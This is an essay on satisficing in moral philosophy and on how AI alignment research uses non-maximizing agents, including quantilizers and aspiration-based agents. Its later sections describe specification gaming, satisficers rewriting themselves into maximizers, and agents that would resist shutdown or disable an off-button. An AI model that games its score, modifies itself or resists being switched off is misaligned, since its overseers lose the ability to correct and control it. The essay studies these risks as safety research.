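An example by Joe Horton shows why some second factor seems necessary. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Most people think you may do nothing, since losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. But if you make the sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* points out that no single threshold for what counts as good enough gives this result. Saving one child is better than saving neither, so any threshold low enough to permit doing nothing also permits saving one.

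In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Chappell uses effort as the second factor. This is close to Mulgan's idea that "good enough" refers to effort in morality. Chappell's theory limits the willpower that morality can demand to some amount *X*. Let *w*(*a*) be the willpower that act *a* takes. Then *a* is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative that takes no more willpower than *X* or *w*(*a*), whichever is greater. A person must therefore do the most good she can with *X*, or with any greater effort she chooses to make.

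In Horton's case, suppose *X* is zero because nobody could blame you for keeping your arms. Then you may do nothing, but saving one child is wrong because you could save both with the same effort. The theory also forbids the man on the couch to interfere, since staying put is better and takes no more willpower.

Chappell measures burdens by willpower rather than loss of welfare because two choices can leave you equally worse off but take different amounts of willpower. Suppose that while sleepwalking you set up a large transfer from your savings to an effective charity, and that you dreamed about it, so the idea no longer seems strange. You would lose as much by leaving the transfer alone as by deciding to give the money, but leaving it alone would probably be easier. He sets *X* at the effort a person must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. Selfish people need more effort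 to show that much concern, so their limit is higher and they cannot use their selfishness as an excuse.

Chappell still believes that a person has most reason to do what is best, and uses the satisficing theory only to say what she can do without being blameworthy. He thinks the most serious objection is that the theory seems to forbid training for a marathon whenever the same willpower could do more good elsewhere. He tentatively replies that a lifelong policy of giving up all such projects might take a great deal of willpower. But he accepts that anyone who would find it just as easy to devote every effort to moral goals ought to do so.

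### Slater's two objections

Slater argued in a 2020 paper that Chappell's theory is too harsh on people who do something generous but not quite the best. Suppose you take your mother out for a meal, though you don't have to. You choose your favorite restaurant rather than hers, even though the total happiness would have been slightly greater at hers. If the effort is the same, Chappell's theory implies that you acted wrongly. Slater admits that a defender could accept this and call it a minor wrong.

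Someone might reply that going to the other restaurant takes slightly more effort because you like it less. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, explains why this doesn't help. If such small differences count, then a person who braves a burning building is allowed to save two people rather than three because he doesn't much like the third. If they don't count, then a person who gives all her savings to the second-best charity because it continues her late mother's work acts wrongly.

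In his 2023 paper, Slater says that small differences in effort in general are the more serious problem. He changes Horton's case so that the second child has a cold that you know you would catch, which makes saving both children very slightly harder than saving one. Each rescue does the most good possible at its own level of effort, so Chappell's theory permits you to lose your arms saving one child and leave the other to die so that you avoid a cold. Chappell wrote that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He hoped to ensure this by adjusting *X* to the circumstances, but raising *X* would make sacrificing your arms obligatory.

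Slater tries grouping similar amounts of effort. Suppose that giving £50 saves a child, each further pound up to £99 does a little extra good, and £100 saves two children. If a donor thinks of everything from £50 to £99 as roughly the same effort, she must give £99 rather than £50. But she need not give £100, which feels like a bigger step, even though one more pound would save another child. The theory could avoid this if it required her to compare £99 with amounts close to it and repeat the comparison at each new level. But then she may have to keep giving more, which is the kind of demand that satisficing was supposed to prevent.

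### Weighing good against burden

Weber proposes to drop the limit on effort and look at how much good each additional burden achieves. If *a* is better than *b* but more burdensome, the ratio between them is

[goodness(*a*) − goodness(*b*)] / [burden(*a*) − burden(*b*)].

An act is right if no alternative that is equally or less burdensome has a better outcome, and no alternative that is more burdensome has an outcome better by enough for the ratio to reach a set threshold. The table applies this to the children, using invented numbers and a threshold of 1.

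| Option | Good | Burden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 0 | 0 | Right: saving both has a ratio of 20/101, about 0.2 |
| Save only one | 10 | 100 | Wrong: saving both has a ratio of 10/1, or 10 |
| Save both | 20 | 101 | Right: no option is better |

Weber also argues that a fixed limit on effort gives the wrong answer in other cases. In one, you have a spare bouquet that your elderly neighbor would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Taking it over is easy enough that Chappell's theory would require it, yet nobody would blame you for staying in. In another, you are stuck on a railway track and can save yourself only by blowing up a full passenger train. Weber thinks you must not do it, even though accepting your own death would take enormous willpower. The ratio of benefit to effort is low in the first case and high in the second.

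Without a fixed limit, the demands can still add up. Suppose every €50 you give saves a life. If the ratio requires the first donation, it seems to require the twenty-first as well, and so on until you have nothing left. The philosopher Ulla Wessels has suggested a "bulk discount", under which more good would be needed to justify each additional burden as the total grows. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because €50 matters more to someone who has already given most of her money away, so the burden rises with each donation and the ratio falls.

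But saving a life is worth so much more than €50 that a donor might have to become quite poor before the ratio falls far enough. Weber does not say what the threshold should be. A high threshold would allow donors to stop earlier, but it would also let people refuse large benefits to others to avoid modest burdens to themselves. So it is unclear how much less demanding his theory is than maximizing.

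Slater had considered a ratio of this kind in 2023, combined with a limit on effort, and rejected it because it goes wrong for people with unusual motives. Suppose Mary is no longer on the bridge, and would lose her legs reaching either the sandbag or a gun. She hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than shooting him. The ratio of the extra life saved to the extra effort is then low, so on this view she may shoot him. Weber's theory has the same result if burdens are measured in willpower. Weber leaves open whether to measure them by loss of welfare instead, which would help, since going to the sandbag need not make Mary much worse off than shooting Bob.

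### What happens to costless modesty

Turri, Chappell and Weber all require the best act when the agent would lose nothing by doing it. On their theories, the hotel manager and the dying warrior therefore act wrongly, since Slote stipulated that neither would have lost anything by doing more. The warrior acts rightly only if great wealth would do his family no more good than comfort, but then he has not settled for less than the best.

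Weber's bouquet example suggests why the manager may seem blameless anyway. In a real hotel, finding out which cabin is best takes some trouble, and a finer dinner means more work in the kitchen. If the family would benefit only slightly, the manager need not bother. Readers may be imagining this small extra effort even though Slote excluded it. Our reaction to the warrior is harder to explain this way, because asking for splendor is as easy as asking for comfort.

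## Would artificial agents be safer if they did not maximize?

Slote's hero knows that great wealth would be better for him. The designer of an artificial agent cannot be as sure that a higher score is better, because the score the agent pursues may be a poor guide to what the designer wants. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. An agent playing the racing game Coastrunners got a high score by circling one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk instead grew large legs and fell over.

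These failures did no harm because they happened in games and simulations. An agent whose only aim is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, since its score doesn't penalize crashes. A more capable agent can search more plans, so it is more likely to find one that scores well in a way its designers didn't intend.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore looked for agents that stop short of maximizing. They call this mild optimization. If someone asks a mildly optimizing agent to paint one car pink, it does so and stops. It does not go on to paint every car it can reach, or keep working for tiny improvements in its score. Having little impact on everything else is a separate goal, and an agent could pursue that to extremes too. If the measure of impact had a flaw, an agent trying to push it to zero would probably find the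 flaw.

### Why a threshold is not enough

Capping an agent's score may not make it mild. Suppose the agent gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it will still prefer a 99.99 percent chance of success to a 99.9 percent chance. It may keep guarding the car, or paint spare ones, as long as each precaution makes success slightly more likely.

A satisficing agent would instead accept any plan with a high enough expected score. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined an agent that gets a point for each paperclip and aims for an expected score of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten paperclips, it has reached that target and can stop. But if the agent can rewrite its own program, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer can expect to make at least as many paperclips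 as a satisficer in the same situation, and the rewriting may be easier than working out a detailed plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous, unless their designers find a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

A commenter on the post added an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to 9.

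The commenter called this example contrived. Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold permits extreme plans, but not that satisficers in general "want" to become maximizers, because an agent that can reach its target as it is has no particular reason to rewrite itself. Whether the agent carries out an extreme plan depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass, which the threshold does not specify. An agent that always tried its highest-scoring plan first would satisfy the rule and behave exactly like a maximizer.

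A moral threshold permits modest acts but does not determine which one an agent chooses. Satisficing consequentialism allows the hotel manager to offer an ordinary cabin, but his character and habits explain why he chooses that one. An artificial agent needs some other way to choose among the acts that meet the threshold. Slote's threshold also only has to exclude acts whose results are too poor, because in his theory the best act is always right. A minimum score would likewise exclude only low-scoring plans, but an AI designer worries more about the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the score.

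### Choosing at random from the best plans

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that does have a way of choosing. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability. For example, it might reflect how likely a human would be to carry out each plan.
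2. The agent ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to picking the distribution's highest-scoring plan.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Since the agent keeps only a fraction *q* of the distribution, it has to scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This multiplies them by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm a plan would do that its score leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Adding up over all plans gives Taylor's bound:

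Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

In words, the expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and one of them would be disastrous. An agent that picks a plan from the base distribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the 100 plans it ranks highest. If the disastrous plan is among them, the risk is 1 in 100, and otherwise it is zero.

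| *q* | Plans kept | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | Certain |

With *q* = 0.001, the agent is a maximizer, so it will pick the disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score. The designer of a quantilizer with a larger *q* does not have to know which plan is the bad one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such a quantilizer's choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

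This definition of "good enough" depends on how common the plans are, unlike the absolute and comparative thresholds that moral philosophers discuss. Suppose someone adds an extremely rare plan that scores a million times higher than any other. A comparative threshold of 80 percent of the best score would then exclude every other plan, but the quantilizer would keep nearly the same plans as before.

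The random choice is essential. Carey points out that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behavior can still settle on a single plan, which may be the one with all the hidden harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues combined random choice with a fixed threshold. Their agent explores every state it can reach, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward met the threshold, and stays there. They designed it for cases where the observed reward may be wrong.

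Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong. MIRI notes that turning into a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if the base distribution makes that very unlikely. Still, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. If the base distribution imitates software engineers who often build maximizing programs, the bound offers little protection.

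### What the bound depends on

A quantilizer can multiply the risk in its base distribution, so the original risk has to be small. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trustworthy distribution would come from. They also warn that designers may be tempted to lower *q*, because results will seem to keep improving until something goes wrong, perhaps suddenly.

The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If the agent in the example makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for someone choosing from the base distribution. The gap can grow faster when a disaster requires several unlikely steps in a row. With *q* = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of three steps can become a thousand times as likely.

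Carey explains another condition in *When to use quantilization*, a post about the same research. The guarantee on overall performance holds when plans can be much worse than their scores suggest, but not much better. Suppose the base distribution contains two equally likely plans. The one with the higher score has a hidden harm of 100, and the other has a hidden benefit of 100. For someone who imitates the distribution, these hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always picks the harmful plan. If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

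Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping figure was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic Carey counted against its true performance. Human players supplied the base distributions. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the real aim than agents trained to maximize the score.

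Quantilizers compared less favorably with imitation. One with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help most. The experiments are better evidence against maximizing a faulty score than for preferring a quantilizer to an imitator.

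Jermyn (2022) raised a related doubt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, where the base distribution is the output of a generative model, such as a language model. He argued that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also needs a lot of computation, since finding one answer in the top thousandth takes about a thousand attempts on average. Quantilizing therefore lets designers choose how much risk to accept for better results, but they still have to decide whether those results justify the risk.

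### Aiming for a range

More recent work has given agents a target with an upper limit, which Armstrong's satisficer lacks. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe agents that aim for a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. One of their examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Buying nine or eleven pieces would miss the target.

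The agent first works out which average results it can still achieve from each situation. It then chooses an action and sets itself a new target that it can meet in whatever situation comes next. Suppose the acceptable average is between 4 and 6, and the action it would like to take leads to 8. It can choose that action half the time and an action leading to 2 the other half, for an average of 5, but then no single attempt produces an acceptable result. One suggested remedy is to prefer actions that keep the variation small.

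Many actions are compatible with the target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. It could stay close to a default behavior, or avoid situations from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues recommend against minimizing even these risks completely, because pushing a safety measure to its limit can also have unintended effects. Their guarantee assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its environment. Even an agent with a modest target, such as getting exactly ten pieces of fruit, might stop people from switching it off before it reaches the shop, unless one of the other criteria prevents this.

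Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, has since worked with Ram Potham on agents that "softly maximize" human power, meaning people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They developed the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β*v), where *v* is the action's estimated value and β controls how strongly the agent favors higher values. An action valued one unit higher than another is twice as likely when β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10. Heitzig and Potham want to limit β because the measure of power may leave out something important.

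Soft maximizing, unlike quantilizing, does not limit how much a mistaken estimate can raise the probability of a harmful action. If the agent mistakenly gives a harmful action an advantage of 20 units, that action becomes about a million times as likely as the alternative, even when β is 1. A quantilizer would make it at most 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, however large the mistake. Soft maximizing also leaves some incentives that worry safety researchers. In one simplified model, Heitzig and Potham found that the agent would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help.

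Work on language models has used "satisficing" in a narrower sense. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes one quality of a model's answers while keeping others above a threshold. In one test, SITAlign maximized helpfulness subject to a minimum level of harmlessness. It met that minimum and, with GPT-4 judging helpfulness, beat the best earlier method by 22.3 percent. But because SITAlign still maximizes a helpfulness score, a mistake in that score could lead it to choose bad answers.

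*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) is closer to Simon's original idea. It studies a rule for choosing repeatedly among actions with uncertain rewards. The rule multiplies an action's share of past trials by the amount by which its reward exceeds or falls short of a chosen level. This favors sticking with an action that meets the level, and trying neglected actions when none does. If no action can meet the level, the agent never settles unless the level is lowered, as it is for Simon's unsuccessful searcher.

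### The designer's reasons

This work does not seem to draw on Slote. Armstrong does not mention him, Carey does not cite him, and the two recent papers on satisficing credit Simon with the idea. The work resembles Slote's theory in structure, since in both an agent may accept less than the best available option.

The designers' reasons are much closer to the ones Pettit accepted. They restrain the agent because its score may be wrong and they expect restraint to produce better results. Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible under a given limit on how much the agent may multiply the base distribution's expected harm. A designer can therefore choose a quantilizer for maximizing reasons. If the designer knew that the score left out no harm, then on Carey's analysis it would be better for the agent simply to take the highest-scoring plan in the base distribution.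 Slote's hero, by contrast, would ask only for comfort even if he were certain that great wealth would be better for him.

But the agent may not share the designer's reason for restraint. If its score always ranks more paperclips above fewer, the score itself gives the agent no reason to keep a rule that limits it to nine. This is why self-modification is a problem for Armstrong's satisficer. The hero is under no similar pressure to change, because he does not want the larger fortune. An agent with an aspiration set is more like him in this respect, since an eleventh piece of fruit does nothing to meet its target.
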